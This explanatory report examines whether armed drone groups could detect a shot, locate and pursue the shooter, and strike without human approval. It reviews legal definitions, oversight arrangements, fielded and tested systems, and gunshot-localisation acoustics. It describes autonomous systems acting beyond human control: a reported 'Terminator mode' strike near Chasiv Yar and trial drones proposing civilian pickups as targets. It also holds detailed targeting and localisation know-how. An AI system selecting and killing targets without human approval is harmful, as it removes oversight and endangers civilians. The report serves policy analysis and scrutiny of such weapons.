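# Automatic Retaliation by Drone Groups: Naming an Attacker as an Enemy and Pursuing It Without Human Approval

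## What would it mean for a drone group to answer fire on its own?

A drone group is a set of uncrewed aircraft that share data and divide tasks among themselves. If gunfire brought one down, the others' software could in principle treat the loss as an attack, look for whoever fired, mark that person as an enemy and strike without a human approving it first. The everyday name for this is "automatic retaliation". Whether it would legally count as self-defence and whether any drone group does it today are separate questions.

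Automatic retaliation by drones is part of the wider subject of autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, according to Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and government experts there recently agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The definition covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. A drone group that found and killed a gunman by itself would meet this definition.

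Suppose six small armed drones watch a road that passes a village near a disputed border between two states. Soldiers, border police, farmers and the school bus all use the road. An operator at a post some distance away follows the drones' video over a radio link. Early one morning, drone 3 disappears from the network. Its last message showed a healthy battery and a position above an orchard, between the road and the first houses. The other five drones are still flying, and there may be a person with a rifle in the orchard.

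### From a lost signal to an attack

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, wrote *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain. For the drones over the orchard, it would have five steps: notice the attack, locate its source, designate the attacker as hostile, pursue it, and engage it.

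Noticing the attack is hard because the only sign at first is that drone 3 has stopped transmitting. A bullet would explain that, but so would a broken motor, a collision with a power line or a jammed radio. If the software mistakes a fault for an attack, the group searches for a shooter who does not exist, and carrying out the later steps correctly will not fix the error. If it mistakes an attack for a fault, it may send drone 4 to fill the gap and lose that one too.

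If there was a shot, the group must estimate where it came from, and any estimate will have a margin of error. If that margin covers an orchard, a courtyard and a stretch of road, several people may be inside it, and the group will identify the one nearest the middle as the shooter.

The hostile designation is the step at which the system marks a detected person or object as an enemy target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on such weapons, uses the corresponding term "target selection" for singling out one target, or one particular group of targets, to be attacked. The system has so far had to work out what happened and where, and it must now judge who someone is. The person in the orchard could be an enemy soldier, a policeman from the drones' own side, or a farmer who was shooting at crows. A wrong answer makes a target of someone the group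 should have left alone, and because the drones share data, one drone's error can reach the other four at once.

To pursue an attacker who moves, the group needs a track, a continuous record of one object's position that links later sightings to the first. Suppose the man who fired walks behind a wall and a man comes out at the other end. If the track continues with a different man, the group has labeled him hostile without any new evidence. Even when the group follows the right man, the pursuit can lead five armed aircraft across the border.

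Engaging is the attack itself. The weapon can miss, hit people next to the target, or arrive after the target has thrown his rifle away. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. An error at any of the four earlier steps can lead to one.

Errors compound from one step to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the first three steps comes out right nine times in ten whenever the step before it did. The group then detects a real attack, locates its source and designates the right enemy in about 73 cases out of 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), before counting errors in pursuit, such as losing track of someone who walks behind a wall. In the other 27, it either lets a shooter go or targets someone it should have left alone. Letting a shooter go may lead to the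 loss of another drone or, if the drones are protecting soldiers, of soldiers' lives, while targeting the wrong person may kill a civilian such as a farmer.

### Regrouping, tracking and attacking

News reports and sales material could say that the drones "responded" to the loss and mean any of several quite different behaviours. The mildest is regrouping, in which the remaining five spread out to keep the road in view and nobody on the ground is worse off. Work expects future weapons to do something similar in the middle of a strike, sharing target information and making up for those that enemy defences destroy. A group can do all of this without identifying who fired. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first issued in October 2025, excludes autonomy in navigation from its definition of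 an autonomous weapon.

A drone group might instead find a suspected shooter, follow him, send his picture to the operator and wait for her decision. The US directive classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous. Its software may acquire, track and identify potential targets and alert the operator to them, as long as she decides which to engage. If she approves the strike and the drones then chase and hit the man without further help, the weapon is still semi-autonomous because she chose the target. The ICRC similarly holds that locking on to a target someone has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous.

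Tracking can still do harm, though. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide to drafting orders on the use of force, distinguishes shadowing, which means observing an object and keeping contact with it, from marking, which means keeping contact from a position that allows an immediate attack. An armed drone that hovers over a man while its operator decides whether to attack is marking him. He cannot tell whether anyone has approved an attack, and he may well shoot again.

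Automatic retaliation here means attacking the suspect without human approval. Until the last moment it can look exactly like tracking, because the drones use the same sensors and fly the same path, and the only difference may be one software setting. Film of drones following a gunman is therefore poor evidence of automatic retaliation. Film of drones killing a gunman is also poor evidence unless it shows what the operator did.

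### Who can stop it

Three arrangements are possible at that last moment. Under human approval, called having a human "in the loop", a person must authorise each attack. Under human supervision, with a human "on the loop", the system may attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, nobody can stop the system once it is running.

The difference between human approval and supervision is clearest when the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is looking at drone 6's picture or has gone to wake her commander. A group that needs her approval doesn't attack, while a supervised group does, because her silence counts as consent. If the radio link is cut, the group that needs approval can no longer attack, and the supervised group becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have made it hold fire whenever the link drops.

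A weapon can be autonomous even if a human supervises it. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous if they can select and engage targets without further input, and asks that an operator be able to end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels. The ICRC, which uses a similar definition, finds that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene. A weapon described only as autonomous may or may not have a human supervisor. It also need not be sophisticated, since the usual definition includes landmines, as Lundgren and Wood point out.

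Rules of engagement, a military authority's orders on when, where and how its forces may use force, govern the choice among these arrangements. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, lists controlling the transition from peacetime to combat as one of their purposes. Near a disputed border, an automatic reply to a rifle shot could start combat before any commander had heard about the shot.

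The two terms in such orders that matter most for answering fire are "hostile act" and "hostile intent". Cole and colleagues define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against a nation, the force itself, or other people or property that the orders designate. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent hostile act. A shot fired at drone 3 might count as a hostile act, and a man raising his rifle towards drone 4 might be showing hostile intent. Soldiers also speak of "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the person or object in their sights is a lawful target.

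Drafters write these terms for people to interpret. A lieutenant can decide whether "imminent" applies by looking at the man, the rifle and the time of day. For software to apply the word, somebody has to define it in terms of sensor measurements and thresholds long before drone 3 takes off. These definitions alone don't determine whether the attack would be lawful.

### A target that was in nobody's plan

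Work explains that a human chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a human activates it. The autonomous search weapons he describes still carried a list of what to look for. One was the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers but never fielded. It was meant to search an area and destroy whatever matched a stored library of approved targets. Its planners knew before launch that it would look for launchers, though they could not know which one it would find.

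The man in the orchard was not on any such list. Something that happened after the drones took off made him a target, and it is over by the time the software assesses it. A missile launcher looks the same when the weapon reaches it, so the weapon can check again before it strikes. A second check may not help with a man who fired half a minute ago, because he may look just like a neighbour who ran out to see what the noise was.

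A landmine also strikes whoever triggers it, though it cannot pursue them as the drones would. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and its general concern about such weapons applies here too. Because sensor readings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, the user cannot know in advance whom it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon, for the whole area and time in which it is active. An officer who switched on a reply rule at dawn would have to consider everyone who might fire a gun near that road during the day, and everyone who might only seem to.

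### Why some want such a rule and others fear it

Speed is the most familiar reason for letting weapons act without human approval. According to Work's CNAS paper, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have had automatic modes since the 1980s because a large raid of aircraft or missiles would overwhelm human operators. Work also describes an American bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition picks its own vehicle within seconds, and putting a human in the loop for each one would take 40 operators. A drone group under fire may have just as little time, because a rifleman who has hit one drone may need only seconds to aim at the next or disappear.

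Another reason to let drones return fire without approval is that radio links can fail. The Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, and an operator can approve only what reaches her screen. If a drone needs approval before it fires, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming its link. A supporter could also argue that automatic retaliation might deter attacks. A bullet is cheap and a small drone has no crew to kill, so a person who shoots at one may expect little response. People might be less willing to shoot if the drones fired back every time.

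Work adds a humanitarian reason. In an analysis of combat operations in Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. He expects AI to help in certain domains and names air defence and air combat, both of which are very different from a road beside a village.

The ICRC fears harm to civilians and combatants, and the escalation of conflicts. It warns that a soldier laying down his weapon to surrender and one about to shoulder it can look similar in sensor data. It also worries that complex forms of what it calls swarm technologies may show emergent behaviour, which a commander could predict only as a range of probabilities. At a disputed border, an automatic response could also start a fight that neither government chose.

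Work is much more willing than the ICRC to let a weapon complete an attack that a person has begun. He holds that a system meets the standard of human judgement if its selection and engagement of a target are part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. The six drones fit this standard poorly, because their operator sent them to watch a road and nobody had decided to attack anyone. A defender of the reply rule would answer that switching it on was the decision, and Work does count activating an autonomous weapon among the decisions that belong to humans alone. But the officer who switched the rule on at dawn was deciding in advance how to answer a shot from someone nobody had yet seen.

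## Does any drone group do this today?

Probably no drone group does this today. There seems to be no public account of a drone group that noticed someone shooting at it, identified the shooter, marked them as hostile, chased them and attacked, all without human approval. The drone groups with the longest combat record wait for an operator to choose the target. In a few trials, a drone has picked its own target, but it was searching for military vehicles, not responding to being shot at.

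Most of the five steps exist separately, but the evidence for them ranges from combat use to a sentence in a press release. Reports of combat use usually come from the army or company involved, and outsiders can rarely check them. Field trials use real aircraft, but the organisers choose the targets and can keep bystanders away. In simulations, the researchers also invent the enemy. A company's claim about its product may rest on any of these kinds of evidence, or the product may not have flown yet.

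### Weapons that react to a signal

Weapons that wait for an enemy to reveal itself have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, circles over an area until it detects a type of radar signal its users chose, then dives at the source. Nobody approves the individual attack. Radars are easy to attack this way because they can keep transmitting while the munition approaches, and civilians rarely have air defence radars. Rifle fire is harder to use as a trigger because a shot lasts only an instant and can come from anyone with a rifle.

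Engineers have been connecting ground robots and vehicles to gunshot sensors for two decades. In 2005 the robot maker iRobot and Boston University showed REDOWL, a small robot that listened for a shot and turned its camera towards the source. CROSSHAIRS, a later project of the US military research agency DARPA, put sensors on a vehicle to detect bullets and rockets and point a gun back at the shooter. These projects covered the first two steps, noticing an attack and locating its source. But each used a single machine on the ground, and someone still has to decide whether a gun pointed at a suspect should fire. Locating a shot accurately from a small, noisy drone is a separate problem.

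The best-documented drone groups in combat don't try to name an attacker as an enemy or pursue it. They run on software from Swarmer, a company that supplies the Ukrainian army. The software has no defensive capability and cannot take evasive action if someone fires at the drones, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. If a soldier shot down one of these drones, the others would not react.

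The closest case to a hunt for shooters may be from Gaza in 2021, when the Israel Defense Forces used a drone swarm to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist. It is unclear how the drones communicated. A rocket launch is also far easier to spot than a rifle shot, and Israel sent the drones to look for rocket crews, whereas nobody had planned to look for the man in the orchard.

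### Carrying on after a loss

Drone groups are better at adapting to the loss of a member than at identifying who caused it. In October 2016, three US Navy jets released 103 hand-sized Perdix drones over California. The Pentagon said that the group had no leader and adapted when drones joined or left it. In trials of DARPA's CODE programme over the Arizona desert in 2018 and 2019, real and simulated aircraft flew together, lost contact with their operators, and reassigned their tasks when unplanned threats appeared. In 2023, the European missile maker MBDA presented a related concept called Orchestrike, in which missiles would exchange data on the way to a target and change their approach if an unexpected air defence system appeared.

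Shield AI, an American company, now promises similar behaviour for LUCAS, a US attack drone that costs about $35,000. If air defences destroy some drones in a group, the survivors will immediately change their route, according to SOFX's *Pentagon taps Shield AI to power LUCAS drone swarms with Hivemind software*. The company says the drones will "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", though one operator will command the whole group. US forces have already used LUCAS against Iran, but that use is not evidence of how the new software performs. In May, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) reported that Shield AI planned to demonstrate the software only this autumn.

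Auterion, which makes computers and software for drones, describes a more aggressive reaction. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told The Economist that when a group loses a drone, another automatically takes over its target. An operator had already selected that target, and the replacement doesn't go after the person who shot the first drone down.

Perdix and its successors showed that a drone group can reorganise itself quickly without waiting for instructions. But retaliation would also require the software to determine why a drone is missing, so they show less progress towards automatic retaliation than they might seem to.

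### Who chooses the target

A typical Swarmer group in Ukraine has three drones, one scout and two bombers, which may carry up to 25 small bombs each. The operator sets the zone where they look for enemy positions. The scout sends back video with possible targets marked, and the operator decides whether to order a strike. The software divides up the work only after that order, choosing which bomber to send first based on each one's distance from the target, battery level and remaining bombs.

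However, a single approval from the operator may release many bombs, because the bombers keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed. The operator can abort a mission, but the system can work with just one transmission a minute from the operator, to make jamming harder. At that rate, an order to stop could arrive most of a minute too late, for instance if a civilian walked up after the first bomb.

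Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, and that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. Both men develop such systems and are urging NATO to adopt them, so they have an interest in a large number and a reassuring description. The figure also covers every mission the software supported, and these may not all have been attacks by several drones together. The Ukrainian officer quoted in The Wall Street Journal, whose unit had used the software more than 100 times, agrees with them on the operator's role. He said that soldiers set the target and the drones do the rest.

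Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, takes a similar approach with a system called Pasika, Ukrainian for "apiary". Its drones fly to an area by themselves and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until someone tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. A National Guard operator told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually controlled drones. This weakens the argument from speed a little, because a group can save a lot of time by flying and waiting without help while a person still chooses the targets.

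InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of an article by Katrina Manson, describes an Auterion demonstration for journalists in which the operator had little to do. At a farm in Maryland, he launched five quadcopters against a working Cold War tank. He zoomed in on the image from the lead drone, picked five spots on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones, carrying chalk instead of explosives, then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. They would have followed the tank if it had moved. Such an attack is semi-autonomous under the US directive, and the demonstration covered only the last two of the five steps.

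Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that software helped identify the target in hundreds of them. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces said he could not comment. "Autonomous" may mean no more here than it did on the farm, because Meier also says that a human commander always checks a target the AI has found before allowing the strike. Bloomberg reports that the drones fight singly in Ukraine, although The Economist thought Auterion's group software might already be in use there. Meier says the technology can already run the whole process without a human, and that whether to use it that way is a political decision.

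In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone rather than a person chose the target. BAE Systems Bofors, an arms maker, flew the drone, which came from its ALMA programme and ran software by Scaleout Systems, a Swedish start-up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, found several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. A person had set its limits and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by to take over.

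The drone was therefore an autonomous weapon supervised by its pilot. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map, that the pilot never had to step in, and that the radio link stayed up throughout. Tom's Hardware stresses that the mission did not need the link. Both accounts can be true, but the mission did not show how the drone would behave after losing its link. It also involved only one drone, which looked for vehicles in a place where the organisers had put them.

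The Pentagon is trying to get whole groups to this point. Its Swarm Forge programme is meant to give US forces new tools for finding and destroying targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026). In an early demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida, one operator commanded three types of armed drone that struck inflatable tanks almost simultaneously, an official told DefenseScoop. Jamison's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026) reports that the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the second round, in June 2026.

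In that round the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some failed and proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the exercise area. A defence official told Bloomberg that these drones were probably relying on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert. Human commanders rejected the targets. If the drones had not needed human approval, they might have attacked the pickups, and people are much harder to classify than pickups.

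The official described the humans in these trials as "on the loop", but he also said that a commander confirms the choice of target. The commanders' rejection of the Chevrolets suggests that the drones had to wait for human approval.

Similar doubts apply to a British exercise in June 2026, in which drone swarms programmed by American, Australian and British soldiers flew over Salisbury Plain. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes them as "autonomously picking out targets" among woodlands. This could mean marking targets on a screen or attacking them, and only marking them is routine.

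### How several drones share a pursuit

If two armed men run from the orchard in different directions, five drones could all follow the nearer one, and the other would get away. To avoid this, the group needs software that assigns each drone to one of the men and reassigns drones when one runs low on power or a third man appears. It also needs a steering routine to keep each drone on its own target.

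Assigning targets can be very simple. Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can attack in salvoes in which the first missile takes the most important target and each later missile takes the next most important. The Russian V2U attack drone uses a similar system. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which fixes its place in the order, and if the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the order, and the drones following it then move up too.

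On 9 February 2017, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Naval Postgraduate School compared simple and complicated methods by flying two groups of small foam-winged aircraft against each other in California. Two aircraft had technical trouble, so ten flew against eight. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* reports that humans sent only high-level commands or a message to engage, and that safety pilots were ready to take over. The aircraft carried no weapons, and a computer on the ground worked out when one would have been in a position to attack another.

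In April that year, cadets from three US military academies fought a larger contest with up to 25 aircraft a side. In one tactic, "Greedy Shooter", each drone finds and chases the nearest enemy. Because the drones don't coordinate, several may chase the same one. A researcher says in Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* that the tactic succeeded about half the time in simulation. A colleague of his had written an alternative in which the drones negotiate, without a leader, over which drone takes which target.

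These contests come closer to pursuit by a whole group than anything on the public record from Ukraine, but they left out the hardest part, which is finding the target among bystanders. In February, GPS gave every aircraft the position of all the others, and in April each aircraft again had information about all the rest. Every aircraft belonged to one of the two teams. A group over a village would have to find its target with cameras, and most of the people it saw would be on neither side.

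Zhang Dong and his colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, China, have since developed HG-STR, a method meant to let a drone group keep pursuing targets when jamming cuts its communications and visibility is poor. The software treats friendly drones, areas to search and possible targets as different kinds of thing, while many older methods treat them much alike. According to SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026), the researchers report a "100 percent kill rate", but only in simulation. They still have to get the software running on the small computers that drones carry and test it in real flight. The simulation result is also little help in judging whether the software would attack the wrong target, because simulated targets are enemies by definition.

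Autonomous steering has advanced further. In a separate test from the ALMA flight, Scaleout flew one drone over snow at −18°C to search for military vehicles such as missile launchers and radar trucks. According to the company's own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), no operator took part during the pursuit. When the drone lost sight of its target, it returned to the target's last known position and searched again. It could also switch to a higher-ranked target without human approval. Scaleout calls coordination among several drones the next step, so this was not yet a drone group.

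This way of resuming a chase suits a radar truck, since a second one is unlikely to be behind the same hill, but in a village the drones could easily follow the wrong man. Neither the assignment routine nor the steering routine would detect the mistake. Both use the target list without checking it, so if the list is wrong, better coordination only sends more drones to the wrong person.

### Reports of attacks without approval

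One unconfirmed report, made public on 10 June 2026, describes a drone group killing people with no human involved at the moment of attack. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), ten drones in a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, cut their communications link around mid-2024, used onboard AI to search for targets, and struck. The report calls this setting "Terminator mode" and claims that the drones killed Russian soldiers.

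If this happened, a drone group has already chosen human targets and attacked them in combat with no supervisor able to stop it. That would go well beyond the Swedish test. It still would not be retaliation, since the drones reportedly set out to search for targets and nothing suggests that a shot triggered the attack. Soldiers near a front line may also assume that nearly everyone in a given area is an enemy, so software that attacks any person it sees there does not need to work out who fired at what. The same software would be useless over a road with a school bus on it, because it would attack the passengers too.

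An engineer may well be able to build a crude form of automatic retaliation now by connecting a gunshot sensor to drones like these. But the defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon has found no single company that can do everything Swarm Forge requires, and hopes to combine the work of several. It is still difficult to give small drones enough computing power and, according to someone from a competing company, to get the radio links to work. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature groups of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because the networks the drones use to share data are hard to extend.

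### What secrecy leaves unknown

Armies don't usually publish their weapons' settings. The Chasiv Yar report took about two years to appear, so a similar test in 2025 might still be secret. The lack of any public case is therefore weaker evidence about the last two years than about earlier years.

Public descriptions can also be too vague to show whether a drone group does this. Lockheed Martin, the American arms company, says its software demonstrated offensive and defensive capabilities for drone swarms at the June round of Swarm Forge. "Defensive" could mean avoiding fire, protecting a base from other drones or shooting back, and these differ greatly in what the software must do and whom they put at risk.

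More such systems are coming. The Pentagon planned a third round of Swarm Forge for September 2026, and on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. These plans don't show that the United States wants drones to return fire by themselves.

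An army that had such drones would have reasons both to hide and to reveal their retaliation rule. An enemy who knew the rule could avoid triggering it, or trigger it on purpose next to a crowd. But the drones could deter a rifleman only if he had heard that they shoot back.

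## Can software tell that a drone was shot at, and from where?

Software can often detect a nearby gunshot and tell roughly which direction the sound came from. It is much harder to establish that the shot brought down a particular drone, or which of several people fired it.

Drone 3 may have gone silent because of gunfire, jamming, a collision, a technical failure or a missile fired from kilometres away. To interpret its sensor readings, the software needs a rough estimate of how often each cause brings down drones in that area.

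### What brings drones down

Public figures on why drones fail are poor. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, gives one of the few breakdowns by cause. He volunteered for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team in the Donbas. The team flew FPV ("first-person view") drones, small single-use attack drones that a pilot steers through video goggles. In 43% of its sorties, the drone hit the target and exploded. In about another 10%, it hit the target but the warhead failed. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, jamming by the team's own side about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off, but the team usually found this before launch.

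Jajcay doesn't say what share of sorties failed because of gunfire. If his categories don't overlap, they leave about 10% of sorties for all other causes, including dead batteries, trees, power lines, bad aim and soldiers shooting drones down. About 47% of sorties failed to hit their target, so gunfire would explain at most about a fifth of those failures. But his team's drones flew straight at their targets and could not really hover. Gunfire could cause a much larger share of losses on a quiet border, where there may be no jammers and a drone that circles over a road for an hour is probably easier to shoot.

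Ukrainian counts of long-range Russian attack drones are quite different. Odessa Journal reports them from an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. On 2 October 2024, Ukraine shot down 78 of 105 drones and attributed another 23 losses to its jamming. On the night of 1 to 2 December, it shot down 52 of 110, some of them decoys, and attributed 50 losses to jamming. The share shot down fell from 74% to 47% in two months, so a figure programmed into a drone could quickly go out of date. The counts don't separate drones shot down by guns from those shot down by missiles.

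Some of the people who publish such figures have an interest in them. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), a post honouring the army's jamming specialists, the Ukrainian 7th Air Assault Corps says jamming stops up to 95% of enemy drones. Robert Brovdi, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, is more modest about his own side's weapons. In Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, he puts the success rate of FPV drones at 20–40% and attributes the failures to failed electronics, jamming and small arms, without giving a share for each.

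Even the total number of losses is in dispute. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Forces News reports that RUSI named Russian jamming as a leading cause. A Ukrainian official put the losses at 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or about 1,300 a month, according to RUSI's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023). The two figures may cover different kinds of drone, and a drone expert told Business Insider that the 10,000 figure was probably too high. Neither figure counts losses to gunfire separately, so anyone setting the software's initial estimate of how likely gunfire is would largely be guessing.

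### How sensors detect a shot

A rifle shot makes two sounds. Gas bursting from the barrel makes the muzzle blast, which spreads in every direction but is loudest in front of the gun. A bullet that flies faster than sound also makes a shock wave, which spreads from its path in a cone. The blast lasts 3 to 5 milliseconds and the shock wave about 0.2 milliseconds, according to *Gunshot Airborne Surveillance with Rotary Wing UAV-Embedded Microphone Array* (Serrenho, Apolinário and colleagues, 2019). Microphones behind the gun don't pick up the shock wave, because the bullet is flying away from them.

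A set of microphones that picks up both the muzzle blast and the bullet's shock wave can usually estimate the shooter's direction and distance with good accuracy, according to *Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (2025), which describes work at the detector maker ACOEM. The bullet outruns the muzzle blast, so the time between the two sounds helps to show how far away the gun is. But *Airborne DoA estimation of gunshot acoustic signals using drones* points out that commercial detectors cannot locate the shooter if they miss either sound. This can happen when a building blocks the direct path to the microphones, a silencer muffles the blast, or the bullet travels slower than sound and so makes no shock wave.

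A camera, particularly an infrared one, can detect a gun's muzzle flash. The flash arrives almost instantly, so software can work out the distance from the delay before the bang. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds means the gun is roughly 100 metres away. But the camera needs a clear view of the muzzle, and in an orchard leaves can block it. Radar can in principle follow a projectile and trace its path back to the weapon, but a rifle bullet is a very small target. Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini (2026), in *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization*, compare sensors for catching poachers and note that rain and foliage interfere with radar, while infrared sensors work poorly in hot places.

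The lost drone's last messages give only indirect evidence of a gunshot, because they describe the drone's own condition. A battery that had been draining quickly suggests a technical failure, and a radio signal that weakened for all six drones at once suggests jamming. A sudden jolt followed by silence is harder to interpret, because a bullet through a rotor, a rotor that snaps by itself and a collision with a power line could all produce much the same readings. If each drone reports once a second, the decisive moment may also fall between two messages.

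Cheap drones may have little data to report. The ones Jajcay's team flew had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation system. Jamming can also block the message that would have helped identify jamming as the cause.

If the other drones detect a shot in the same second that drone 3 reports a jolt, gunfire becomes a much better explanation for the jolt. But if people are firing often, some shot will coincide with almost any failure.

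### Turning directions into a position

Software estimates where a sound came from by comparing when it reached different microphones. If two microphones are half a metre apart, the sound reaches one at most about 1.5 thousandths of a second before the other. To find the delay, the software shifts one recording against the other until they match best. It then combines the delays from several pairs of microphones into a direction, or bearing.

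A bearing alone places the shooter somewhere along a long line. Most systems that locate sounds on the ground from a drone estimate the direction but not the distance, according to *A Review on Auditory Perception for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. A second drone in a different place can supply another bearing, and the shooter should be where the two lines cross. Serrenho and colleagues also describe locating the shooter with one drone, by extending its bearing downwards until it meets the ground on a digital map.

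Distance enlarges any error in the bearing. An error of 3° moves the line about 6 metres sideways at 120 metres, and an error of 8° moves it 14 metres at 100 metres. The angle at which the lines cross also matters. If the errors of two drones are independent, the typical error in position is approximately

√(e₁² + e₂²) / sin γ

where e₁ and e₂ are the typical sideways errors of the two bearings and γ is the angle between the lines. Take two drones, each 100 metres from the gun and each with a typical error of 8°. If their lines cross at a right angle, the position is off by about 20 metres. If the lines cross at 20°, it is off by about 58 metres, because two nearly parallel lines can shift a little and cross somewhere quite different. An error of 20 metres might stay inside the orchard, whereas one of 58 metres could put the shooter in a house or on the road. Drones strung out to watch a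 road won't necessarily be in good places for locating a gun.

Rotor noise makes the bearings less accurate. *Bearings-only aerial shooter localization using a microphone array mounted on a drone* (2017) lists it among the reasons few people had used drones to locate shooters, along with small payloads and imprecise control of the drone's position. The blast gets weaker with distance while the rotors stay just as loud. Engine noise causes a similar problem for ACOEM's detectors on military vehicles, making them miss more muzzle blasts, raise more false alarms and put the shooter in the wrong place more often.

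Echoes can also mislead the software, because a blast that bounces off a wall arrives from the direction of the wall. The software may then report a second shot or put the shooter in the wrong place. In a trial by Wang and colleagues with 32 sounds, an older detection method produced up to three false alarms per sound where echoes were strong. Their own method, which discards any sound that closely resembles one heard just before it, produced one false alarm in the whole trial.

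### Tests from the air and on the ground

Serrenho and colleagues ran probably the most informative public test from a drone. They fixed four microphones to a DJI Phantom 4, a small commercial quadcopter, and hovered it at a Brazilian army range, between about 9 and 60 metres up and no more than 120 metres from a 7.62 mm carbine. Over 247 shots, the average error in direction was 8.4° with one method and 9.6° with another. Between 70% and 73% of the estimates were within 10° of the true direction.

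The drone's estimates were least accurate when it was in front of the gun. Outside a 35° cone extending from the muzzle, 93–96% of the estimates were within 10°. Inside the cone, the shock wave and the blast sometimes overlapped, and the sound was probably too loud for the microphones. Anyone who aims at a drone puts it inside that cone. The other drones may get better bearings from the side or from behind, but those behind the gun can't use the shock wave to estimate how far away the gun is.

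The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because the team cut each muzzle blast out of the recordings by hand. They also did not calculate the shooter's position. They found afterwards that the drone's compass had been off by about 9° in one set of shots and 17° in three others, probably because of interference from other electronics on board. Because they knew where the gun was, they could estimate the correction from the gunshots, and the results above include it. A drone over an orchard would have no known gun to check its compass against, and a 17° error would put the estimated direction about 30 metres off target at a distance of 100 metres.

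Most other research on locating sounds from drones has been for search and rescue. That was the purpose of 82% of the 49 studies from 2014 to 2024 reviewed in *Drone-Based Sound Source Localization* (Chevtchenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025). Only three of the 49 located sounds in real time on board the drone. A drone group would need to do this to find a shooter within seconds, perhaps with its radio links jammed.

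Microphones on the ground are better at locating gunshots. In *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues analysed live shots recorded in Pittsburgh by fixed sensors belonging to ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection company where they work. With six or more sensors, the system located 96% of the shots to within 15 metres. The group over the orchard has only five drones left, and they are noisy and moving.

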